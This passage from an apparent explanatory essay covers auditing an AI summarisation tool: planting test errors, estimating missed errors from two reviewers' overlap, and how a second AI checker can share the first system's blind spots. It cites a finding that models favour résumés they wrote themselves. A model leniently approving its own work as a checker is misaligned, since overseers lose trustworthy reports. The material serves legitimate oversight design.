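A planted error could reach a real briefing if nobody removes it. Users may also blame the tool for errors the manager added and trust it too little, so they need to learn afterwards which errors were planted.

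### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two people can estimate how many errors remain with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose two reviewers separately read the same set of summaries. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 40 per cent. If that reviewer notices 40 per cent of all errors, the 20 they found imply a total of 50. In general,

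estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

which here is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12, or 38 different errors, so about 12 remain unseen. The estimate is rough, since with numbers this small the total could easily be anywhere from the 38 they found to about 64.

The formula assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. This assumption fails if both have the same blind spot. Suppose the summaries also omit 40 important interviews, and neither reviewer can tell because neither has read the originals. The true total is then 90, but one reviewer still finds 30 errors and the other 20, with 12 found by both. They estimate a total of 50 and conclude that 12 errors remain, when there are 52.

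The estimate can be much too low even when the blind spot is partial. With 40 obvious errors and 60 subtle ones, two reviewers who each notice 60 per cent of the obvious errors and 5 per cent of the subtle ones will find an average of 27 errors each, with between 14 and 15 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 50, half the true number. The overlap is large because both reviewers find many of the same obvious errors, which makes them look more thorough than they are.

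Reviewers who work differently are less likely to miss the same errors. One might start from the summary and check each claim, while the other starts from the documents and looks for what is missing. But if each looks for only one kind of error, they will find few of the same errors and the estimated total will be too high. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, with two in common, the estimate would be 300. Both should look for every kind of error and, if they find enough, estimate the total for each kind separately.

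### Using a second AI system as a checker

A second AI system can review far more outputs than a person can, but it may share the first system's errors. Suppose both systems answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second system will, on average, repeat four of the first system's mistakes and disagree with the other 16, so it will flag 80 per cent of the mistakes. If it repeats 15 of them, it will flag only 25 per cent.

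The poor checker will also look more reassuring. It agrees with the first system on 90 answers, 15 of them wrong, while the independent checker agrees on only 68, four of them wrong.

Recent evidence suggests that language models share biases. The models that Guey and colleagues tested all had the same leanings on workplace topics, so none would have been a good check on those leanings in another. Xu and colleagues found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves, which suggests that a model may also be too lenient when it reviews its own work. These studies measured general tendencies, though, and two models with the same leaning can still make different mistakes in individual cases.

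An organisation can measure how much the two systems' errors overlap by running both on cases with known answers and counting how often the checker is wrong when the first system is wrong. The two-reviewer formula can't replace this test, because its estimate will be too low if the systems share a blind spot, as it is when human reviewers share one.

A checker is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. Looking up every cited document in a library catalogue will expose invented sources without relying on a model's output. A second model has some chance of detecting an omission from a summary if it receives the original interviews, but almost none if it receives only the summary.

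### Who should pay for the checking

If comparing a summary with its source documents takes three hours, an audit of 200 summaries takes 600 hours, or 15 forty-hour weeks. No analyst could justify that for their own use. But if 50 analysts use the same tool, the audit works out to 12 hours per analyst, and all of them benefit from the findings. An organisation can therefore have good reason to run checks that would take too long for any one member to do alone.

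The organisation can also use the audit to write a much better warning than "AI can make mistakes". If the audit shows that the tool underplays interviews that contradict official statistics, the organisation can tell analysts to read those interviews themselves and keep using the tool for other work. The warning gives them no reason to distrust its translations or its summaries of uncontested material.

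Such a warning can go out of date when the developer updates the tool, because the update may remove the old bias or replace it with a new one. Repeating the paired test with the interviews would show with little effort whether the known bias remains, but finding a new one would require another audit.
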